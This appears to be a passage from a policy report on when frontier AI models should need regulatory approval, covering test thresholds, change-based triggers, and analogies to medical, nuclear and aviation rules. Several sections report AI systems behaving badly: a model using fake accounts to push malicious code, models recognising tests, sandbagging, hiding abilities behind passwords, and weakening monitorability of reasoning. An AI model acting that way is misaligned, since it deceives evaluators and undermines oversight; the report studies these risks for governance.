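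METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. If METR is right, the case for safety weakens every time the models improve, and if their ability were measured wrongly, there would be little else to rely on.

### Scores close to the threshold

Chance can decide whether a model near the threshold needs approval. Suppose a test has 100 tasks of similar difficulty, and a developer must seek approval if its model completes 50 or more. A model that completes such tasks 45% of the time on average has an 18% chance of reaching 50, and one that completes them 55% of the time has a 13% chance of falling short.

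More tests can make this worse. If the developer tests ten checkpoints at the 45% level, the chance that at least one reaches 50 is about 87%, assuming independent results. A developer whose model is above the threshold could also repeat the test until the model fell short. The rule should therefore either fix the number of attempts in advance and combine the results, or use a larger test. With 1,000 tasks, a model at the 45% level would almost never reach half.

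Many dangerous abilities can't be tested with 1,000 independent tasks, because few experts can supervise a realistic biological or cyber exercise and each exercise takes a long time. How much a model speeds up AI research is even harder to measure. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration has a range of about 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz. If a law required approval when a model doubled the pace of progress, a model with that estimate could be far below the threshold or well above it.

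False alarms also cost money. Constantin reports that Astra's possible Critical rating led OpenAI to adopt stronger monitoring, which adds about 20% to its use of computing. A company that paid this for a model just below the threshold would have wasted a good deal of money. Still, where the feared harm is very large, an authority should accept more false alarms than missed crossings, for example by requiring approval at 40 successes out of 100 instead of 50.

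### Models that suspect a test

A test may also mislead because the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. This concern is well documented for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will break rules when given the chance. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such a test in 96% of cases. A model that considers this possibility doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, but good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model has a reason to behave well only during the test.

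During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this was because training had improved or because the newer models recognised that it was a test.

Capability tests are less vulnerable to this problem, because a model that suspects a test can distort the result only by performing worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that some models could sandbag when told to, but found no evidence that they tried it on their own, according to the law firm CMS in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

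That evidence is a year old, and sandbagging may now be harder to catch. Testers look for it partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let people and other models oversee an AI agent. In AISI's pre-release tests, many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to InfoQ, OpenAI also reported a substantial decline in how well monitors could use Astra's written reasoning.

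Training a model can partly check whether a low score reflects its real ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues taught models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the ability back. An authority could require the same treatment before accepting a low score. This check works only if the testers have good demonstrations, which they may lack for a task that no human can do well. It also doesn't show how a model will choose to use its abilities. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, because training may have taught them to do well on the tests. For now, it is safer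 to base a legal trigger on what a model can do than on what it seems inclined to do.

### Finding out before the crossing

Even a perfect test can show that a model has crossed the threshold only after the developer has trained it, and perhaps used it. OpenAI had early evidence about Astra during development, but by then the model existed and someone could have stolen it.

A safety margin is the simplest answer. The law would require approval at an alert level below the real threshold, low enough that an ordinary model couldn't go from there to the threshold before its next test. For a 40-hour threshold, the alert level would be about 13 hours with tests every six months and about 22 hours with tests every three months (see the table above). Today's best public models, at 27 hours, would need approval now under either schedule. With monthly tests, they wouldn't need it until they reached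 33 hours.

Frequent tests therefore let an authority leave harmless models alone for longer, which gives developers a reason to accept the tests. However, Anthropic's experience suggests that good elicitation is hard to do quickly. The margin also relies on a forecast of the growth rate. If the pace of progress suddenly doubled, a margin meant for six months would last three.

Developers can also forecast a planned model's capabilities from smaller models. They train several in the same way, measure how scores rise with compute, and extend the curve to the planned model. The forecast is more reliable for skills that improve gradually than for long tasks in which every step has to work. If an attack has 20 steps and the model completes each one with the same probability, independently of the others, raising that probability from 90% to 95% raises the chance of completing the whole attack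 from about 12% to 36%.

| Success on each step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

Testers who measured only complete attacks would see almost no success and then a sudden jump, even if the success rate on single steps had risen steadily. They can avoid some surprises by measuring the steps separately, but they have to know what the steps are, and a stronger model may find a different route. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities will change suddenly with scale. Forecasts are useful for deciding when to test and how to secure a training run, but they are too uncertain to replace testing.

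Testing checkpoints comes closer to detecting when a model crosses a capability threshold. A developer could run cheap automated tests every week and call in experts when a checkpoint reached the alert level. A checkpoint straight from pretraining may do badly only because it hasn't learned to follow instructions or use tools, so testers would first have to fine-tune a copy. If they skipped this step, the weekly scores could stay low until the model was nearly finished.

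The expert tests would take weeks, and the developer would have to decide whether to keep training in the meantime. Stopping every time would be expensive when many alerts prove false. If the developer continued, it should at least keep the model contained. After the review, the authority would have results for a checkpoint several weeks old, while the developer would want approval for the newest one.

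## Measuring change from an approved version

If the authority approves the older checkpoint, it needs a rule for how far the newer one may differ before the developer has to apply again. A delta trigger is a rule of this kind. The authority approves one version, and a later version needs fresh approval when the measured difference between the two, d, exceeds a limit, L:

d(later version, baseline) > L

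If approval depends on how much a model has changed from an approved version, small fixes can go out without delay, while a large improvement needs approval whether it came from training, merging or better tools. The legislature has to choose what to measure, how much difference to allow, and which earlier version serves as the baseline. A poor choice of baseline can make even a strict limit ineffective.

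### Capability, behaviour, safeguards and use

No single measurement covers everything that might make a changed model more dangerous.

| What changes | Example | What an authority could compare |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model finds software flaws that it used to miss | Success rates on the same tests |
| Behaviour | The model gives different advice about the same symptoms | How often it gives each kind of answer |
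| Safeguards | The developer loosens a filter on dangerous requests | The share of such requests that get an answer |
| Use | Software for ranking job applicants starts judging staff for promotion | Records of purposes, users and permissions |

A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its capability stays the same. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a case in which fine-tuning cut how often a model recommended urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. A medical exam might well have missed this, because it tests medical knowledge rather than the advice a model tends to give. Nobody had analysed the checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, so it was also unclear when the advice shifted or whether it did so gradually.

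For safeguards, a lot depends on how the law expresses the difference from the approved version. Suppose the approved version refused 98% of dangerous requests and the current one refuses 96%. Refusals have fallen by only about 2%, but the model now answers twice as many dangerous requests. This change would exceed a 25% limit on the rise in dangerous answers but not a 25% limit on the fall in refusals.

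Limits on changes to capability and safeguards can apply in one direction only, because a developer shouldn't need approval for making a model worse at hacking or for strengthening a filter. Limits on behaviour are harder to set because changes in either direction can do harm. For example, a model that recommended urgent care to everyone would fill hospitals with healthy people.

Separate limits can also miss a combined change. Suppose a new version succeeds 20% more often when it helps with an attack, answers 20% more of the dangerous requests it receives, and has 20% more users. None of these increases reaches a 25% limit, but together they raise the expected number of successful attacks by about 73%, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728. An authority would therefore want to see the measurements side by side, even if each has its own limit.

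### How the baseline decides the result

Suppose each version of a model scores 5% higher than the one before on some measure of dangerous ability. If the law compares each version with the last one, and requires approval for a difference above 25%, no version ever needs approval. Yet the ability after n steps is:

ability = starting ability × 1.05^n

After 14 steps it has nearly doubled. If the law instead compares each version with the one the authority approved, the fifth step passes the limit.

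| Version | Ability (approved version = 100) | Difference from the last version | Difference from the approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 122 | 5% | 22% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |
| 14 | 198 | 5% | 98% |

Under this baseline, smaller steps don't help the developer avoid approval. With steps of 1%, it would need approval at the 23rd version, when the ability had grown by the same 25%. If each version is compared with the last one instead, a developer can avoid approval forever by releasing more often. If "the last version" could mean the last checkpoint, saved a few hours earlier, the difference would almost always be tiny.

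The baseline should normally move to the newer version when the authority approves it. If it stayed at the original version, every version after the fourth would need approval, much as every later checkpoint exceeds a cumulative compute threshold once a line of models has crossed it. With a moving baseline, the developer in the table would apply at versions 5, 10 and 15.

Another possible baseline is the best publicly available model, because refusing approval prevents little misuse if a criminal can already get an equally capable model elsewhere. That argument is reasonable for misuse, but it has little to do with whether a model might escape its developer's control. This baseline also makes one company's duties depend on another company's conduct. Suppose the best public model also starts at 100, and then a rival releases one at 150. A limit set 25% above the best public model would rise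 from 125 to 187.5, so the developer in the table would first need approval at version 13 instead of version 5. If the whole industry improved together, nobody might need approval at all. For the leading company, the best public model may be its own last release, which brings back the problem of small steps.

The last approved version is therefore the best baseline for deciding who must apply. The best public model is more useful later, as one of several things the authority considers when deciding whether to approve.

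A developer with several approved versions could still choose, for each test, the one that makes a new model's increase look smallest. Suppose the authority has approved one model that is strong at hacking but weak at biology, and another that is the reverse. If the developer merges them, it might compare the result with the first model on hacking and the second on biology, and report no increase in either. The law should require developers to compare a new model with the same approved version on every test.

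The limit has to suit the pace of development. At the rate METR measured in November, with task length doubling every 3.6 months, a 5% step takes about eight days. The 14 steps in the table would take about three and a half months, so the example is plausible. A 25% limit on task length would require a new application roughly every five weeks. If each review took two months, as filings in Beijing do on average, the newest model would be about 47% ahead of the version under review by the time the authority decided, and the next application would be overdue. A 100% limit would require an application every 3.6 months, which an authority could barely manage, but it would let a model double its ability without review.

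To compare the versions fairly, the developer must keep the approved version and test it under the same conditions as the new one. If the developer has since improved its tools, it should test the new model with the new tools, and the approved model with both the old tools and the new ones. Comparing the two models with the new tools shows the effect of training alone. If the developer's products now use those tools, the authority also needs to know how much the new model with the new tools differs from the approved model with the old ones.

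### "New" and "substantially modified" in the FRONTIER Act

American legislators have come closest to a delta trigger with the phrase "substantial modification". The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, uses it to determine when a developer must publish a report. The wording would cause much more trouble if approval depended on it.

The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model "is deployed", but it uses the same phrase for training when it counts a model's compute. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also uses the phrase as a general term for all the training that follows the original run. The mismatch was already in a June discussion draft, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

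In the January-to-September example, the tools added in September are new features, so they count as a substantial modification if they make a risk assessment necessary. But customers use July's retrained model through the same interface and under the same name, so its deployment has arguably not changed. A literal reader could conclude that the browser needs a report and the retrained model does not.

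The July version might still need a report because the duty also covers "new" models, but the bill doesn't define "new". If any new set of weights makes a new model, then "new" covers training and "substantial modification" covers changes in how a developer offers existing weights. That division is sensible, but it means a developer owes a report for every minor fine-tune that it deploys. If only a model trained from scratch is new, the July version doesn't need a report, and no amount of continued training would require one.

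The definition also lacks a baseline. A "significant change" could mean a change since yesterday's version, since the last public report or since the first release. A developer that added ten small features, one a week, could argue that none was significant.

The Under Secretary must set criteria within 180 days, and these could make a developer's last report the baseline by requiring it to count all changes since then. The criteria could do less about training, because they must stay within the meaning of the definition, which concerns deployment, and the rulemaking clause doesn't mention "new". The developer would be the first to judge whether a model includes a substantial modification under those criteria, since each large developer's published framework must describe how it determines this.

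Congress could fix most of this with two definitions. Any change to the weights would create a "new version". A "substantial change" would mean that the model's capability, behaviour, safeguards or use differed from the last reported version by more than a stated limit. An approval law could use the same definitions, changing only "reported" to "approved".

### The European definition and its exception for planned changes

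The EU AI Act also uses the phrase "substantial modification", but applies it to high-risk AI systems such as recruitment software, not to general-purpose models. It means a change after the system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

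The baseline in this definition is the assessment, so a provider can't avoid the definition by comparing each update with the previous one. The preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. *Update Opacity* (2026) adds other examples, such as turning a system that supports human decisions into one that decides automatically.

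The definition sets no numerical threshold. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* notes that even a fall of about 18 percentage points in urgent-care advice doesn't settle whether a new assessment is due, which remains a legal judgment. CERRE describes several changes to a recruitment tool that might or might not meet the definition. An employer might extend the tool from entry-level jobs to all vacancies, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, adjust the scoring weights through the vendor's own settings, or receive an update that replaces the underlying general-purpose model.

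EU law on other products is more specific about danger. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that under the Machinery Regulation, an unplanned change is substantial if it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. An approval law for AI models could borrow this wording, which would cover a model that learns to do something dangerous for the first time. A percentage can't express that change well, because any increase from zero is infinitely large.

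The exception for planned changes is the most useful part of the European definition. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, the text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the initial assessment. A provider can therefore get a range of future changes assessed at once. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that range. A broad range takes more work at the start but avoids assessments later.

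Someone still has to notice when a system leaves the range. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that an agent's behaviour can drift as it updates its memory and selects different tools. Unless the provider limits these processes and can replay them, it can't tell a real change from random variation, so it can't determine whether its assessment still applies.

CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, but suggests that providers periodically check whether a series of updates, each too small to count on its own, adds up to a substantial modification. This check is a sensible addition to any rule that requires approval based on change from an approved version, because it works even if nobody measured every step. CERRE also warns that the checks would make compliance more burdensome.

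### The Joint Research Centre framework

General-purpose models have no intended purpose, so the definition for high-risk systems doesn't apply to them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds EU law unclear on what a model is and how much change makes a new one. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, commissioned a study of that question from outside experts. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose deciding whether a modified model is new at least partly by how much its behaviour has changed. They think there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one.

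Their preferred method starts with a capability profile. Testers estimate the model's level in each of four broad cognitive domains, using test questions graded by difficulty. They do the same for the modified model and add up the differences:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

Suppose the original model's levels are 3.0, 4.0, 2.5 and 3.5, and the modified model's are 3.2, 4.1, 2.5 and 4.3. The distance is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.1. The study also discusses using only the largest difference, 0.8 here, but uses the sum because it handles successive changes better. If each ability keeps moving in the same direction, the distances between successive versions add up exactly to the distance from the original. If some updates reverse earlier changes, they add up to more than that distance.

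Because of that property, an authority could track drift by adding up the changes measured at each update. If the tests were exact, the total would never underestimate how far the model had moved from the approved version. With real tests, chance errors would also add up, so after many updates the total could pass the limit even though the model had hardly changed. A direct comparison with the approved version would then show whether the model itself had passed the limit.

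The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions, using a similarity score called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The full form of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option, while a simpler form counts only the chosen answers. Suppose two versions each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is about 0.71, where 1 would mean identical answers. A capability profile might show no difference between the versions because their accuracy is the same, even though one answer in ten has changed.

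Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the capability profile because general-purpose models do many kinds of work and a broad measure depends less on the choice of test. That breadth is reasonable for deciding whether a model is "new" in a general sense, but it is a serious weakness in an approval law, because a model could become much better at designing pathogens while its four broad levels barely moved. The distance also treats improvement and deterioration alike. It would be zero for the browser and memory added in September, because it compares models and not whole systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest extending the profile to propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, but leave that for future work.

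Because full testing is slow, the study also looks at signs of change that are quicker to measure, including cost, compute, the amount and variety of data, and how far the weights have moved. None works for every method. Storing weights with fewer digits to save memory, for instance, takes almost no compute but can damage performance. The study therefore proposes applying one method at several strengths to several models, measuring how each model's profile changes, and checking whether the strength predicts the change. For example, it suggests storing the same models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight.

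The study offers a way to measure change but did not run the experiment, so it provides no evidence yet about how much change is typical or dangerous. It leaves policymakers to set the limit. According to the European Commission (2025), the collection of studies that includes this study informed the guidelines on general-purpose models, which in the end used a share of training compute as the sign of a new model.

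### Approved plans for changing medical software

American law has a detailed version of the European exception for planned changes. Since December 2022, Congress has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, the manufacturer uses the plan to list the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and release each one, and assess the benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the approved plan.

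For example, the plan for software that looks for strokes on brain scans might let the manufacturer release versions retrained on scans from additional hospitals, as long as each version misses no more strokes than the cleared one on a fixed set of test cases. The manufacturer has to apply again if it wants the software to look for tumours as well.

An AI authority could use the same arrangement. When it approved a model, it could also approve in advance security repairs, updates to the model's factual knowledge and further training up to a stated amount of compute. Each new version would have to pass the same tests, with no dangerous capability above an agreed level and no increase in the dangerous requests it answers. Routine updates would then take as long as the tests, instead of two months.

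The effects of changing a general-purpose model are harder to predict than those of changing stroke software, which has one job and a few obvious measures of success. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and training it for one can affect others. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. A plan for a general-purpose model therefore has to rely on testing each finished version rather than on the description of the change. Even then, tests of one system may miss effects on others. In CERRE's hospital example, a plan of this kind covered the update that could make the other systems less reliable.

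### Drift through equivalent devices

Medical regulation also offers the best-known example of drift. Under a route called 510(k), a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, often without new clinical trials. The new device may then serve as the comparison for later devices, including those made by competitors.

In a 2013 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, three researchers traced the ancestry of a metal hip implant that its maker, DePuy, recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed it replaced. The chain went back more than fifty years and included 95 devices. Each new device had been judged close enough to earlier ones, but nobody had tested the final combination in patients before it went on sale.

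The FDA compares a manufacturer's own updates with the version it last cleared, which prevents drift between applications. But the hip implant still drifted from one application to the next, because each clearance established only that a device was about as safe as its predecessor. AI models could drift in the same way. If an authority approved each new version because it was only 30% more capable than the last approved one, ten approvals would allow almost a fourteenfold increase in capability. A change from the approved version is a good reason to require an application, but the authority should base its decision on the model's total risk, not just the increase.

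American law has two useful precautions. If a device has changed under an approved plan, a later device must be compared with the version from before those changes, so planned changes can't move the baseline. The FDA also stopped accepting "split predicates", in which a manufacturer compared its device's purpose with that of one product and its technology with that of another. The same objection would apply to comparing a merged model's hacking level with that of one approved parent and its biology level with that of the other.

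An AI developer that keeps the old weights can run the first approved version and the latest one on the same tests in an afternoon, whereas nobody can put a 1960s hip implant and a modern one into the same patient. The disadvantage is that AI changes faster, so a chain of 95 versions might take a year or two instead of half a century.

### The nuclear rule on changes without approval

A nuclear power plant changes constantly, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't approve every change. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator may make a change without prior approval if it doesn't alter the technical specifications in the licence and meets none of eight criteria. The operator needs approval, for example, if the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident already analysed, or make a different type of accident possible. The operator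 decides for itself whether a change needs approval, keeps a written evaluation for inspectors and sends the NRC a summary of its changes at least every two years.

One of the criteria, especially relevant to AI, is that an operator generally needs approval to depart from the evaluation method used in its safety analysis. Otherwise it could make a risky change look harmless by adopting a more favourable calculation. An AI developer could do the same by replacing a hard hacking test with an easier one, so changing the test should need approval even when the model stays the same.

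The nuclear industry's guidance, which the NRC has endorsed, also has an interesting way of handling drift. The baseline is the plant's safety report as updated, so it moves with each change. But an increase in the radiation dose from an accident counts as minimal only if it uses up no more than a tenth of the remaining distance to the regulatory limit. After n such changes, the remaining margin is at least:

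remaining margin = original margin × 0.9^n

If the limit is 100 and the calculated dose is 60, the first change may add 4, the next 3.6, and so on. After 14 changes the dose is still below 91, and it can never pass 100. So a moving baseline can be safe if the permitted steps shrink as the product approaches a fixed limit. Under the same rule, a model with a task length of 27 hours and a danger threshold of 40 could increase by at most 1.3 hours in the first step.

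The rule is hard to apply to AI models because it relies on a long, fairly complete analysis of how a plant can fail. An operator can judge whether an accident is of "a different type" because it has a list of the types already analysed. No developer has such a list for a general-purpose model, and nobody can calculate the model's accident frequencies. The permitted 1.3 hours would also be smaller than the uncertainty of the measurement.

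Self-assessment is also risky, even in a careful industry. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011, and concluded that the new design needed no prior approval under 50.59. In January 2012 a tube in one generator leaked after unexpected vibration, and inspectors found early wear in many other tubes. The company permanently closed the plant in 2013. A full review might not have predicted the vibration, but the NRC's inspector general later criticised how the agency had checked the company's evaluation. An AI authority that let developers screen their own changes would need inspectors who could redo the tests and check a sample of the changes that developers had called minor.

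### Amended certificates and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers can change a design by amending its type certificate, the official approval of the design, instead of applying for a new one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the 737 MAX in 2017 under a certificate that dates back to the first 737 in 1967. Under the rule for changed products, the areas affected by a significant change must generally meet current safety standards, while unaffected areas may meet older ones.

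The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and let it act on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

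An international review for the FAA found in 2019 that separate groups had each received only fragments of information about MCAS, so officials had trouble seeing what the whole system could do. It recommended assessing how every change affects the complete aircraft, including the crew. The same approach should apply to AI. If a developer submits better memory, looser permissions and another round of training to different reviewers, each may find only a modest change, so the authority should test all three together.

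The change to MCAS also came after the early safety analysis, so some of the documents did not match the approved aircraft. Similarly, an AI developer may keep training a model while the authority reviews a checkpoint. The approval should identify the exact weights, tools and permissions that the authority examined, and the developer should have to report any later change to the figures in its application.

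Boeing had a financial incentive to present the MAX as a small change. Airlines wanted pilots to move from the older 737 without expensive simulator training, and a prominent new system might have made that harder. A delta trigger would give AI developers the same incentive, because keeping a change below the limit would save them months. That is a strong reason to have someone other than the developer choose the tests and take the measurements near the limit.

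The exemption for unaffected areas does not transfer well to AI models. Engineers can often show that new engines don't affect an aircraft's passenger doors. But training can adjust weights throughout a model, and fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it hostile in conversations unrelated to code. After any further training, a developer should have to repeat all the dangerous-capability and safeguard tests, including those in subjects the training wasn't meant to affect. If a change is confined to the scaffolding, such as a new browser, the developer may be able to show that some of the old results still apply.

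## Approving the developer or limiting the pace instead

Even with a well-chosen limit on change, an authority would have to decide every few weeks which updates matter. Some critics conclude that a law cannot depend entirely on any single event when development never stops. They would rather supervise the company or limit how fast it may develop models, through compulsory waiting periods or a cap on the compute it uses for research.

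### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a frontier AI law should apply to large developers, whatever models they have at the time. They say it makes sense to regulate drugs as products, because a drug's maker can do little to make it more dangerous once it has left the factory. A safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, so American regulators mostly supervise the bank. They think an AI developer is more like a bank, because the safety of its models depends on continuous monitoring and security.

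Some risks don't come from any particular model. A foreign government might steal an important training method and build its own models with it, or an employee might sabotage the safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. An authority that approved each model separately could miss the danger of connecting them.

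Their approach also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. At regular intervals, a developer would disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm, whatever the company called it.

This works well for disclosure but less well for approval, because a developer unsure whether a gain is "substantial" would have to make the same risky guess as under a delta trigger.

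A stricter version would license the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, without endorsing, nuclear-style supervision with operating licences and continuous inspections as the strictest option. An authority could examine a company's security, testing methods and staff, grant a licence for a year, and suspend it if standards slipped. The company would then know in advance that it could lawfully train. But a careful company can still build a dangerous model, so the authority would also need to approve particular acts, such as publishing weights.

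### Registration and assessors in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, already places many of its duties on companies. It sorts these companies by revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Deployment and incident reports |
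| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also registration, a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

A large developer would have to renew its disclosure statement every year to keep developing, deploying or operating frontier models, and sooner if the details changed or it transferred ownership of a frontier model. The specific penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year. A company at the bottom of the large-developer tier spends an average of $333 million a year on AI, so the penalty would add about 1% to that spending. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance. Registration would amount to approval of the developer only if Congress set standards for registering and let an official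 refuse companies that didn't meet them.

The assessors that the Commerce Department would license for very large developers come closer to real supervision. An assessor would examine the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including the risks from internal use. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems, and the assessor would have another seven to give an opinion on whether those corrections are enough. The developer could keep training and deploying models throughout.

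The bill also requires an assessor to submit a supplemental report within seven days if it decides, between reports, that new capabilities or material changes to a model have invalidated an earlier favourable finding. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so the Secretary can consider an emergency order. These duties depend on an expert's judgment rather than a numerical limit, so they could apply to a merged model or a better memory as easily as to more training.

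That flexibility is useful, but the assessor has to notice the change, and the developer chooses which assessor to hire. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act. But people could sue it over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct. The standard is also very hard to apply, because the assessor must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That could mean weighing faster medical research against a small chance of a mass-casualty attack.

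### Evaluators inside the company

An assessor that reports twice a year could easily miss a model that staff started using between reports. Amodei therefore wants the law to require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company and have roughly the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company's safety practices are adequate and whether it follows them.

Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily. *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, announced that six METR staff had received such access and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps for the whole industry.

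Embedded evaluators would be especially useful for enforcing a rule on internal use, which outsiders can't otherwise observe. Someone who can read the company's messages and see changes to permissions could report when a checkpoint starts doing real work. But the evaluators can't stop that work, and a company can withdraw access it gave voluntarily. A law would have to guarantee the access, decide who pays the evaluators and require a public authority to read their reports. Evaluators may also grow reluctant to criticise people they work beside every day.

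Another form of standing supervision is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules bind its members by law. An article in Lawfare, which covers national security law, proposes one for all frontier developers. The body would enforce its own rules, and companies could appeal its decisions to the government agency that supervises it and then to a federal court. The executive branch is already considering the idea. Such a body could probably revise a test or a definition much faster than Congress. Critics fear that the industry would control the body or that it would stifle development, though the article argues that careful design can limit both problems.

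### New entrants and spin-offs

Any rule based on a company's size has to account for companies that grow quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research last year or plans to this year. A well-funded start-up would therefore fall under the law as soon as it budgeted that much.

The FRONTIER Act's test for a large frontier developer uses only past figures, and it requires revenue as well as spending. An independent start-up that raised $5 billion, trained a frontier model and sold nothing would not meet it. The start-up wouldn't have to register, pay for an audit or report on the risks of internal use, even if it used its model only internally. Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue test for companies that spend enough.

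Established companies might also split their spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with this, for example by treating banks under common control as one business. With only five to ten frontier companies in the United States, such splits would also be obvious. The House bill counts affiliates together, but its definition mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly.

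A genuine spin-off is harder to deal with. Suppose a group of researchers leaves a large developer, founds an independent company and buys one of the developer's models. The two companies are not under common control, and the new one isn't a frontier developer under the bill until it starts training a frontier model itself, so it could run the purchased model without registering.

Dangerous abilities may also spread to companies well behind the frontier, through distillation or cheaper training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this may be the more serious objection and admit they have no very good answer. They still think the largest developers would need special supervision, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first. That is probably right, but because dangerous abilities may spread, supervising a few large companies can't be the only protection against misuse.

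### How a waiting period would work

Amodei also wants to limit how fast AI improves itself. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, a company could not use a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. It could still use older models for research, and the rule as quoted does not stop it from testing or selling the new one.

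Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A waiting rule still needs a start date. If the wait begins when training ends, a developer that trains continuously has no such date. If any further training restarts the wait, a company that fixes a fault every week could never use the model for research. If the wait begins with the first checkpoint, a three-month training run could use up all 90 days before the model had learned anything dangerous.

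*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period for each checkpoint. The developer would send an auditor a hash of the checkpoint, a short fingerprint computed from its exact weights. Staff could then only run safety tests on that checkpoint or continue training it until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90. Because every checkpoint has its own wait, nobody has to decide when training ended. A developer that filed a hash every day under a 14-day rule could always use a checkpoint that was two weeks old.

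That arrangement guarantees time for testing, but the testers couldn't examine a new checkpoint thoroughly every day. They would probably study one in depth and look for changes in those that followed. annawang also considered forbidding the developer to train the next checkpoint during the wait, but rejected the idea because developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing and better training methods would accumulate in the meantime.

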